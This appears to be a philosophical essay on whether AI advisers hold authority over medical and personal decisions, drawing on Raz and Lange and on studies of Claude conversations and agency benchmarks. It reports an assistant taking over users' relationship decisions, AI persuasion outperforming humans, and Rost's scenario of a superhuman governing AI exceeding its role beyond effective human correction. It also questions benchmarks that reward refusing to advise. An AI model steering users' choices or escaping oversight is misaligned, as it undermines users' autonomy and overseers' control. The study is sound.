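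Zagzebski regards an authority as someone who does what we would have done ourselves if we had spent years acquiring the skills and studying the evidence. This describes a pharmacist well but an AI system less well, because the system may reach its answer in a way that no amount of study would have led the patient to. So the case for letting the system's answer replace the patient's own reasons has to rest on the system's track record.

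Lange thinks that replacing one's own reasons is especially risky with AI. Users who know how often a system is right may assume that it has already taken account of whatever they know. A system also shows fewer signs of going wrong, such as hesitation or self-doubt, than a human expert does, and it may shape what its users see in ways they don't notice. If it gives only a verdict, users who give up their own reasons have no others to replace them. This last worry applies more to software that reads X-rays than to a chatbot, which will give reasons on request. But Rabanos and Spaić warn against taking a language model's account of itself as a guide to how it works, so the reasons a chatbot gives may not be what produced its answer.

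Lange argues instead that users should treat a system's output as one reason among others. In practice, he thinks they should defer to a system with a proven advantage unless the question lies outside the area for which the system has been validated, there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors, a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

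Zagzebski's view and Lange's often lead to the same action. The earlier patient choosing between two doses could replace her pharmacist with an equally accurate AI system. Its recommendation would be right about 93 per cent of the time when it matched her opinion and about 86 per cent of the time when it didn't. If she counts her own opinion as evidence, she should therefore be a little less confident in a recommendation that differs from it, but she should still take the recommended dose. Her opinion changes what she does only if she has much stronger evidence, such as the old rash missing from her file.

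### A user who cannot judge the other evidence

Lange claims three advantages for his view. It keeps professionals thinking, so they don't lose the skills they need when a system fails. It gives a reason based on accuracy rather than morality for keeping people in control, because someone must notice when a system faces a case it can't handle. And it explains why it can be reasonable to distrust a system that nobody has shown to be reliable.

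These advantages are clearest for a doctor using a diagnostic tool. They are less clear for a patient who asks an assistant at midnight whether she can take a painkiller with her heart drug and is told that she can. She doesn't know how the two drugs interact, so she has nothing to weigh the answer against. She also doesn't know where the system has proved reliable or which errors it tends to make. If a night pharmacist is available, she could call to see whether he disagrees. She could mention the rash, but she can't tell which other facts about her health the system needs. If none of Lange's four exceptions occurs to her, his rule requires her to defer, so for her it works almost exactly like Zagzebski's.

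Two of the three advantages then largely disappear. She has no pharmacology to forget, and she isn't in a position to oversee the system, although the rule shows why somebody should. The third advantage holds up better, because she can reasonably refuse to trust an assistant that nobody has tested on questions like hers. Lange thinks that few current systems meet his standard, and that narrow tools for reading medical images come closest.

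If she asks the assistant whether to marry, she is in a much better position, because she has most of the evidence herself. Popowicz draws a similar contrast between a layperson who asks the physicist Peter Higgs about particles and a patient who asks her doctor about treatment. The layperson's observations of everyday objects are unlikely to help Higgs, whereas the right treatment depends on two things the patient knows: how she feels and whether she would accept a shorter life to live better. Lange's view seems most useful for personal decisions like these, where even an accurate forecast from an outsider is only one thing to consider.

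One advantage of AI systems is that people can measure their accuracy more precisely than a human expert's. A researcher can test a system on 1,000 past prescriptions in an afternoon. If it gets 900 right, its accuracy on similar cases is probably within two percentage points of 90 per cent. Checking a pharmacist's last twenty cases would leave a margin of more than ten points. This difference is one of degree, and it gives people more reason to trust a system about doses. But it doesn't help with questions such as whether a marriage was a good idea, which may have no agreed answer to score against.

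### An adviser whose role has no edge

Customers know what to ask a pharmacist because she works in a pharmacy. If a customer asked her whether to leave his wife, she might well have a view, but both of them would notice that he had changed the subject. A general AI assistant answers questions about doses and marriages in the same window and the same confident prose. A user can ask about the side effects of a drug that lowers her sex drive, then whether to tell her fiancé about it, and then whether to marry him at all, with no change of setting to mark the move from medical questions to personal ones.

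This breadth reduces what a system may direct. On Raz's theory, authority is piecemeal, so an excellent record on drug doses gives a system no claim to settle questions about marriage. Success in one area can still make it seem entitled to more authority. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes three ways this could happen to an AI system with a limited role in government. Legislatures might give it more tasks because it did the first ones well. It might exceed its role in a crisis and get approval afterwards because the results were good. Or its role might be defined so vaguely that the role expands without anyone deciding that it should. The patient's conversation about her drug resembles the third case, though she can end the conversation whenever she likes.

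AI systems advise on a wider range of subjects than most human experts, but this is probably a difference of degree, since village priests and grandmothers have long given advice on both illness and marriage. This breadth can also help. A pharmacist who sees only a prescription may never learn that the patient is a violinist, while an assistant that has been helping to plan the patient's concerts could warn that the drug may affect them. Knowing about the concerts gives the assistant a good reason to raise the subject, but not to decide the dose.

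### One system and millions of users

If 1,000 patients each ask a different pharmacist about the same new combination of drugs, and the pharmacists are right 90 per cent of the time and err independently, about 100 patients will get the wrong answer. If they all ask one AI system that is right on about 90 per cent of such questions and gives everyone the same answer, either none of the patients or all 1,000 will get the wrong answer. The average number of mistakes is the same, but patients who compare answers will no longer find any disagreement. Asking the same system twice isn't a second opinion, so Lange's exception for disagreement between comparable authorities would be of little use to them.

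Small biases in personal advice could be even harder to see. Suppose an assistant's wording leads an extra two couples in every hundred to separate. Among a million couples, that is 20,000 separations, and no couple could detect the bias from their own conversation. A thousand human matchmakers might have such biases too, but each would have picked them up separately, and some would lean the other way.

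However, faults in one system are easier to study and correct than faults spread across a thousand people. Researchers could ask it about invented couples who differ only in income or religion and compare the answers. Books and newspaper columns have also given bad advice to millions, so an AI system's reach seems to differ from theirs in degree, though the difference is large. Wider reach doesn't make a good answer worse for the couple who receive it, but it means a system should have to meet a higher standard before anyone lets it make the final decision. This fits Adams's view that people who could do more harm must be more trustworthy.

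### Who can change the advice

According to Lange, one advantage of AI systems is that they work without the social and economic pressures that give human experts conflicts of interest. A chatbot, for example, earns no commission when a couple marries. But the company that built the chatbot may want customers to come back, or may own a dating service, and can change how the chatbot answers. The conflict of interest may therefore move from the adviser to the company, where users are less likely to notice it.

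A company can change the advice its AI system gives by retraining it, without needing a human adviser to cooperate. A pharmacy chain that wanted to push an unsuitable drug would need its pharmacists to go along, and some would refuse or tell a journalist. Each of them has a licence and a conscience that the chain doesn't control. This is closer to a difference in kind than differences in breadth or scale are. Retraining also makes a system's track record weaker evidence of how reliable it is now, because a patient who checked it in March may be consulting a different system in April.

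Commercial secrecy makes such changes harder to catch. Rost discusses COMPAS, a program that some American courts have used to predict whether a defendant will offend again. Its developer treated the method as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when sentencing, but required warnings about their limitations and did not let them determine the sentence. Rost points out that COMPAS is a simple statistical model that people could have understood had they been allowed to see it. Later research found that COMPAS predicted no better than untrained volunteers given very little information.

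A company could partly address this problem by announcing changes and letting outsiders repeat the tests after each one. People could then tell more easily whether they should still trust the system about doses. A couple who wanted to make their own choice would also object to a secret change because a stranger had tried to influence their decision without telling them.

### What an AI adviser may do better

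Some differences favour the AI system. Lange mentions that, in narrow applications, systems don't get tired. A patient can ask for the same explanation six times, in simpler words each time, without making anyone impatient. She may also find it easier to ask a machine an embarrassing question.

An AI system has no professional standing to protect. Under *McCulloch*, doctors may still leave out treatments that they and a responsible body of their colleagues consider unreasonable. An assistant could list those treatments too, with the evidence for each, and the patient could ask her doctor why he hadn't mentioned them. She might learn that they were useless, or that her doctor disliked a risk she would happily take. Some of the doctor's power over the decision comes from choosing which treatments to list, and the patient would now have a way to question that choice.

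An adviser can also help someone reason about a decision without telling them what to decide. Popowicz argues that people go to experts for many things besides true beliefs, such as understanding and guidance in how to think about a problem. An assistant might ask an engaged couple what they have quarrelled about most this year, whether they have discussed children, and what each of them would regret. It could describe how similar disagreements have turned out for other people and leave the decision to the couple. Deciding this way may give them the kind of understanding that Hills thinks deference leaves out. It doesn't guarantee that they decide freely, because the choice of questions can still push them in one direction. For example, asking only about quarrels would probably lead many couples to call off their engagements.

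Help of this kind may even reduce the authority of human experts. A patient who learned to use an assistant well might judge her dose as accurately as the kidney specialist did, and the pharmacist would then have no authority over her, for the same reason. She and the assistant would be roughly the hybrid that Ferrario and his colleagues describe. If she only copies the assistant's answers, she has replaced one adviser with another and understands no more than before. Either way, the pharmacist loses his claim to authority over her unless he starts using the assistant too.

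Most of these are differences of degree, since some doctors are patient or humble too. The differences let an AI system be useful on more matters, but they don't give it more authority to direct people's decisions, because someone who can now judge a question for herself has less need of direction.

### When the gap in ability keeps growing

All of this assumes that people can more or less follow and check what an adviser tells them. Rost argues that theories of government have always relied on a similar assumption without stating it, namely that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar mental ability. To see what happens without this assumption, Rost imagines an AI system far more capable than any human or institution across many areas of government. A constitution limits the system to a specific task, such as checking that countries keep a treaty. Elected bodies keep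 all other powers, can override or dissolve the system, and must renew its role periodically. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job.

Rost then assesses this arrangement on six dimensions, each of which is supposed to be necessary for acceptable government.

| Dimension | What it asks | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Fails, and needs new theory |
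| Accountability | Can others make it explain itself and face consequences? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't cope? | Fails, but better design might help |
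| Institutional resilience | Can government carry on if it breaks down? | Fails, but better design might help |

Legitimacy fails because citizens may be unable to follow the system's reasoning even with full access to it. Rost distinguishes this from the secrecy around COMPAS, which a court order or better research tools could in principle remove. Philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of non-domination is that people are unfree if somebody has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. A constitution may give people a right to overrule the system, but Rost thinks this right means little if they can't tell when to use it or can't enforce their decision. Subsidiarity fails because a system that outperforms everybody will always seem to be needed for one more task. Resilience fails because everything depends on a single system, though several systems that check one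 another might reduce this risk.

With human experts, one check can make up for the failure of another. A central bank that explains its decisions badly may still have to answer questions from legislators, who can replace its governor. Rost argues that these checks stop being independent when the gap in ability between an AI system and the people overseeing it becomes very large, because each check requires someone who can judge the system's work. The gap grows gradually, but at some point the result looks like a difference in kind.

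Rost considers the objection that a framework drawn from democratic theory was bound to reject such a ruler, and replies that the same framework gives mixed results for human institutions and that some failures may show the limits of the theories rather than of the system. A more serious objection seems to be that checking an answer is often far easier than finding it, even if a system much more capable than people reasons in ways they can't follow, as Rost expects. Someone who could never have solved a hard crossword can see that the solution fits, and a patient can tell whether a drug no human would have discovered has stopped her seizures. Rost's conclusion applies best where results are slow, disputed or hard to attribute to the system.

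Rost thinks that Raz's theory offers the most promising defence of an AI system's authority, because it allows people to follow an authority whose reasoning they can't reconstruct, provided they can judge its record. But a very capable system might change the conditions in which people judge it and shape the measures they use. A more capable system would therefore have a stronger claim to be right, but people would find that claim harder to check. If Raz is correct that authorities must be knowable, a system could become too capable for anyone to know that it had authority.

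An AI personal adviser is much less alarming because its user can ignore it. She also needs only reasons that make sense to her, not ones every citizen could accept. But she could come to depend on it so heavily that ignoring it no longer seemed possible, and she would then have the same trouble checking it.

Good benchmark results wouldn't settle whether an AI system should decide for a patient. A benchmark compares a system's answers with answers already marked as correct. Suppose 80 of every 100 patients choosing between two operations would, on reflection, prefer the one that offers a longer life, and 20 would prefer the one that lets them walk. A system that always recommended the first would score 80 per cent while being wrong about every patient in the second group. A better system would use details about each patient's life, such as that she lives up four flights of stairs and walks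 her dog every morning. But no record would show how much those walks are worth to her compared with three more years of life, and she may not know herself until she has to choose.

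## How AI systems and their users handle personal decisions

A patient who doesn't know how much she values her morning walks might ask an AI assistant to choose her operation. Nobody has counted how many people do this, but there is some evidence about how often people hand over decisions of this kind. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with the AI assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

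### How often people hand decisions over

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. One model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests. Another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales, two of which concern reserved decisions.

*Value judgement distortion potential* measures how far a user leaves moral judgements to the AI system. It is mild if the user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion but keeps the final say, moderate if he regularly asks whether he is a good person, and severe if he trusts only Claude's ethical guidance. *Action distortion potential* measures how far a user leaves value-laden decisions and actions to the system. It is mild if the user asks "should I send this now?" and severe if he hands over many decisions in different areas of life.

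Severe cases of each kind made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate cases were more common. The researchers looked more closely at 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential for value judgements and 13,172 for actions. If these all came from the main sample, they made up about one in 190 and one in 114 of its conversations.

These averages are a poor guide to conversations about personal matters such as marriage, because software development made up about 40 per cent of all conversations. Fewer than 1 per cent of the software conversations had moderate or severe potential for any kind of distortion, including false beliefs about the world, compared with about 5 per cent of those about health and wellness and about 8 per cent of those about relationships and lifestyle.

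In some conversations about romance, users repeatedly asked what to say next. Claude wrote the exact words, including emojis, and told them how many hours to wait. They apparently sent the messages and returned for more help. In other conversations, users asked whether a partner was manipulative or whether they themselves were in the wrong. Claude gave a moral verdict and sometimes told them to leave. Users almost always asked for these verdicts and rarely challenged them.

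The ratings are rough. Sharma and colleagues compared them with human ratings and found that over 95 per cent were within one level. But the scale has only four levels, so a program that rated every conversation mild would also be within one level on all but the severe ones. The researchers also warn against treating their figures as precise.

A high rating also doesn't mean anything went wrong. The researchers say a doctor has the same kind of potential to distort a patient's decisions, because she controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient knows. Whether she does distort them depends on whether she acts as the patient would want.

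### Approval now and regret later

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whether of value judgements, actions or beliefs about the world.

People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a reply that left the decision with them. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the ratings may capture only short-term satisfaction, but could also reflect a lasting wish to defer. Some people seem to have that wish, since about a quarter of participants in one of the lottery experiments would pay to have somebody else choose.

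Approval matters because developers often train a *preference model* to predict which replies people will like, and use its scores to shape the assistant. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over a decision or confirming a dubious belief, and collected 32 replies to each. Choosing the replies that one of Anthropic's preference models scored highest didn't make the assistant do these things more often, but it didn't reduce them much either.

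Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted. They came back to say that the words weren't really theirs or that they should have trusted their intuition. The researchers found signs that a user had acted against their own values in about 270 conversations, or 0.018 per cent of the main sample, but found no such signs for value judgements.

These figures are probably too low. A woman who leaves her husband in December after Claude calls him manipulative, and regrets it in March, will probably tell her sister rather than reopen the old conversation. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they would miss her regret. Even if she did come back and say she regretted the separation, they might not learn whether she also regretted letting Claude judge her husband.

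User satisfaction is weak evidence that an AI system has handled a personal decision well. Most users who acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed kept believing them and expressed no regret.

Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. The researchers don't know why. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or they may have had fewer simple errors to complain about, leaving a larger share of personal conversations among those rated.

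### Whether an assistant should decline to decide

Users may often ask an assistant to decide for them, and perhaps it should refuse. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) treat such refusals as one of six ways an assistant can support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to shape her future by acting. They tested 25 language models on 3,000 simulated messages. Another model graded each reply, usually by deducting points for each fault from a starting score of ten.

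In the "Defer Important Decisions" test, an invented user asks the model to make a major life decision and says he will do whatever it recommends. In early trials, models consistently left the decision to the user, so the researchers added arguments for why the model should decide, such as the user being under too much stress.

Across all six behaviours, the models gave low to moderate support to agency, with large differences between developers. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at "Avoid Value Manipulation", which tests whether a model will go along with a user's unusual priorities. For example, if a user cared more about palindromes than money, a model that tried to talk him into taking the money would lose points, even if it left other users' big decisions to them. An overall score can hide this kind of difference, and Sturgeon and colleagues discourage using the benchmark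 as a leaderboard.

The test for important decisions assumes that people shouldn't rely on current models for consequential choices in a single brief exchange. Sturgeon and colleagues argue that such reliance could make the user less of a source of her own actions. This reasoning combines a point about accuracy with a point about autonomy, and either can hold without the other.

Suppose a nurse writes two paragraphs about her awful manager and asks whether to resign. The model has no information about her savings or whether she has children, so it should hesitate to advise her, as a human adviser would. But an assistant that had helped with her budget and job applications for a year might have this information. The risk of giving bad advice would then be a much weaker reason to hesitate, but any reason for her to make the decision herself would be just as strong.

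When a user asks whether to quit her job, an AI assistant that refuses to give an opinion does not necessarily make the decision more her own. The assistant could say that in her position it would stay until it had another offer, because she has only two months' savings, but that it would change its mind if the job were making her ill. She could check that reasoning against her own situation and reject it. If the assistant says only that the decision is hers, she learns nothing that would help her make it.

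Adding a polite disclaimer to a verdict doesn't help much if the user has already said she will obey. But it can affect the model's score. Sharma and colleagues found that their automated grader for the 360 prompts sometimes classified identical advice differently only because one reply added something like "but you know best".

To find out whether AI systems support users' agency by declining to give a verdict, researchers would have to study the users as well as the replies. They could randomly assign people facing a real decision to receive a refusal, a verdict alone or a verdict with reasons, then ask them months later to explain what they did and why. People who received reasons might well explain their decisions better than those who received a refusal. If so, a benchmark that rewards refusal would favor replies that do less to support agency.

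### Rules that developers write for their models

Developers have written their own rules for how AI models should handle users' personal decisions. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tells the model to respect people's right to decide matters within their own purview. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude is supposed to weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec tells the company's assistant to point out when something about a user's plan seems wrong, but to leave the final decision to the user. It also forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda.

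Anthropic's rule resembles the weighing reading of Raz's independence condition, but gives extra weight to autonomy. OpenAI's is somewhat closer to the domain reading, since it leaves the decision with the user even when the assistant thinks he is making a mistake. The two rules would often produce the same reply. Neither seems to prevent an assistant from telling the nurse that it would resign in her place, as long as it doesn't pressure her. Both require the assistant to judge which decisions belong to the user, which is hard in cases like the violinist's dose.

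AI models don't always follow their developers' written rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 published rules, using the developers' own models as judges, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20 per cent. The real gaps could be larger, because a judge might miss the same problems as a model from the same company. But the rules covered much more than autonomy, so the result doesn't show how often models take over a decision that belongs to the user. The December 2025 conversations can't show how often this happens under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, because they took place before Anthropic published it.

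### What people say they would keep

Transcripts show how people use existing AI assistants, while surveys can measure how much they would want to delegate to more capable ones. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person considered nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and rated how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

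Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, and mental health and emotional support had the lowest, at 1.51. For mental health tasks, 31.8 per cent of answers were "none", compared with 10.4 per cent for travel. This fits the idea that people want to keep the more personal decisions. But 10 per cent of the mental health answers were "the entire amount", so people disagree about which decisions those are.

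Trust in the AI system was the strongest predictor of wanting more automation. After adjusting for other factors, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with wanting about 0.47 points more automation. Each point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling was associated with wanting only 0.08 points less.

One result provides only limited evidence against Raz's view that people have most reason to decide for themselves when a choice helps to determine who they are. After the same adjustments, how much people thought a task affected their long-term well-being or identity did not predict how much of it they wanted to keep for themselves. But the survey asked about well-being and identity in a single question. A drug dose can matter greatly to someone's well-being but have nothing to do with her identity, and she may be glad to leave it to a machine. The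 analysis also adjusted for the area of life, which removes any difference between, say, travel and mental health that identity might have explained.

Wheeler and colleagues argue that people often want an AI system to do much of the work while they keep the final say. Some said so in their written answers, including one who wanted the system to find an appointment but ask before confirming it. People explicitly asked to review, approve or override the system's actions in only 8.8 per cent of the usable written answers, though others may have taken this for granted.

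The survey is also limited because its tasks were hypothetical and its participants were unusually comfortable with AI, with about 62 per cent describing their attitude to it as positive or very positive. It asked how much of a task the system should do, which isn't quite the same as asking who should decide. Someone might decide for herself to end a relationship, then let an assistant write the whole break-up message.

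### An adviser's answers and its reasons

Whether people accept an adviser may also depend on the reasons for its advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 121 people in the United States and Britain. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers.

Suppose someone who cares more about other people than about achievement must choose between a friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. One adviser tells her to go to the party because it would show her friend that she cares. Another also recommends the party, but because it would be good for her reputation. A third appeals to her concern for her friend but tells her to stay home, since looking after a friendship includes not exhausting herself. The researchers call the third adviser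 aligned with her reasons but not with her decision.

When participants chose which adviser to ask, they picked the one that shared their values but recommended a different decision from the one those values favoured 40 per cent of the time. They picked the adviser that matched both their values and the favoured decision 31 per cent of the time, and the one that matched only the decision 29 per cent. Park and colleagues suggest that people may like an alternative recommendation when it appeals to values they share.

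A simpler explanation is that people chose advisers who recommended the option they already preferred, and the advisers' reasons hardly mattered. The researchers inferred from the questionnaire which option each person's values favoured, but they didn't ask which option she would choose. Two of the three advisers recommended the favoured option and the third recommended the other. If people preferred the other option in 40 per cent of cases and always chose an adviser who agreed with them, the third adviser would get 40 per cent of the choices. The other two would share the remaining 60 per cent, and they did so almost equally, although only one gave reasons that matched the person's values.

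The experiment gives little evidence that people rely on an adviser because of its reasons. The researchers could have tested this with a fourth adviser that recommended the less favoured option for the other reason. They had written such replies but didn't show them to participants.

A more convincing result came when the researchers later described new situations, such as a conflict with someone close or a set of job applications to screen, and let participants reject all three advisers. Participants did so in 12 per cent of choices when the adviser would just be consulted, and in 38 per cent when it would act on the person's behalf. The situations were the same, so the difference probably comes from the adviser's role. The figure was 27 per cent when the adviser would draft a reply to a friend, but those situations were different.

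People with stronger priorities among their values were also more likely to write to their friends themselves. The third of the sample with the strongest priorities rejected a draft in 41 per cent of their choices, compared with 16 per cent for the third with the weakest. Perhaps they thought a reply to a friend should express something of their own, as Scanlon thought a present for his wife should. But this part of the analysis was exploratory, and all the choices were hypothetical.

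### Deciding for someone who no longer can

The case for letting somebody else decide is strongest when a person can't. If a patient's heart stops while she is unconscious, someone else must choose whether doctors should try to restart it. She can leave instructions in advance, but she can't foresee every illness. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) explored whether an AI system could speak for her.

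In workshops in Singapore, 15 people aged 40 or over told an AI system, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, what they valued in daily life and how much pain or expense they would accept to live longer. They then imagined themselves in five situations, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. In each, they said whether they would want resuscitation before seeing the system's recommendation and its reasons.

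Participants said they agreed with the system in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7 per cent. But in nine of those 65 they had first chosen the opposite, so the system matched their original choice in only 56 cases, or about 75 per cent. A rule that gave all 15 people the most common answer for each situation would have matched 53. This comparison is slightly unfair to the system, because nobody could have known the most common answers beforehand, but it suggests that the system's knowledge of each person's values added little.

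Sim and colleagues report that human proxies misrepresent patients' wishes in about a third of cases. The system's results can't be fairly compared with that figure, because its users were present, had just described their values to it and could correct it after each round. A human proxy may have to rely on a conversation from years ago.

The changes of mind are harder to interpret. The system recommended the opposite of what the person had chosen in 19 cases, and people switched to its recommendation in nine of them. It may have helped them see what they really wanted. One participant said it gave her words for what she was feeling. But it may also have led them to abandon a choice that was already right for them. In a real emergency, the person would be unconscious, so nobody could ask them which had happened.

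An AI proxy might also miss a person's reasons for a choice. One widow in the workshops chose resuscitation in most situations, although she knew it often fails, because she wanted her children to know that somebody had tried, so that they wouldn't feel guilty. A system that used only her chances of recovery would have missed that reason.

In cases like these, the patient can no longer make the choice, so letting the proxy decide doesn't take it away from her. Otherwise, a relative or a doctor would usually decide. One participant said she would trust the system over relatives who wanted her to live at any cost. But a patient can reasonably care who speaks for her as well as whether they get it right. Another participant trusted the system because she had trained it, but she still wanted a human witness because being alone with it felt cold.

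### Influence without a directive

A sufficiently persuasive adviser can determine what people do without having any authority over them. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

These results are about debates and donations, and people may be harder to persuade about whom to marry. But the results weaken a common reassurance about AI advice, that the user can always ignore it. The difference between advice and a directive protects people only if they can weigh the advice and reject it. A couple ordered to separate will at least notice that someone is trying to make their decision for them, but if an assistant persuades them over several weeks that they are unsuited to each other,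 they may think they worked it out for themselves.

A person can be persuaded without losing control of her decision if she could still have rejected the argument had it been a bad one. A woman who learns from an assistant that her fiancé's debts are much larger than he told her has good reason to change her mind, and she makes a better decision because of it. An assistant could also change her mind by flattering her or by repeating one worry until she stops considering anything else. If success is measured by how many people changed their minds, both cases count as successes.

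Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained use of AI systems, one by Kirk and colleagues and one by Luettgau and colleagues, that found no lasting benefits to psychological or social well-being. These findings don't refute the claim that an AI adviser could meet Raz's normal justification thesis, since good decisions don't always make people feel better. But anyone who wants to defend an adviser's authority by its results would need evidence of greater benefits than these trials found.

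### Acceptance and legitimacy

Some users already treat Claude as an authority. Sharma and colleagues examined 539 conversations that their classifier had flagged as examples of this. Users most often treated Claude as an expert or mentor, but some called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday things. The classifier also mistakenly flagged a number of conversations in which the user wanted Claude to call him "Master".

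The users who asked Claude for permission may have given it something like legitimacy in Weber's sense, if they were serious. Researchers could measure how many such users there are and how closely they follow what Claude tells them, but that wouldn't show that Claude had any right to be obeyed.

Better data on results would also leave part of the question open. Suppose researchers followed 10,000 couples for ten years and found that those who did what an assistant told them were happier and hardly ever regretted it. This would be good evidence that the assistant judged marriages better than the couples did, but it would not be good evidence that a couple who ignored it had done anything wrong.
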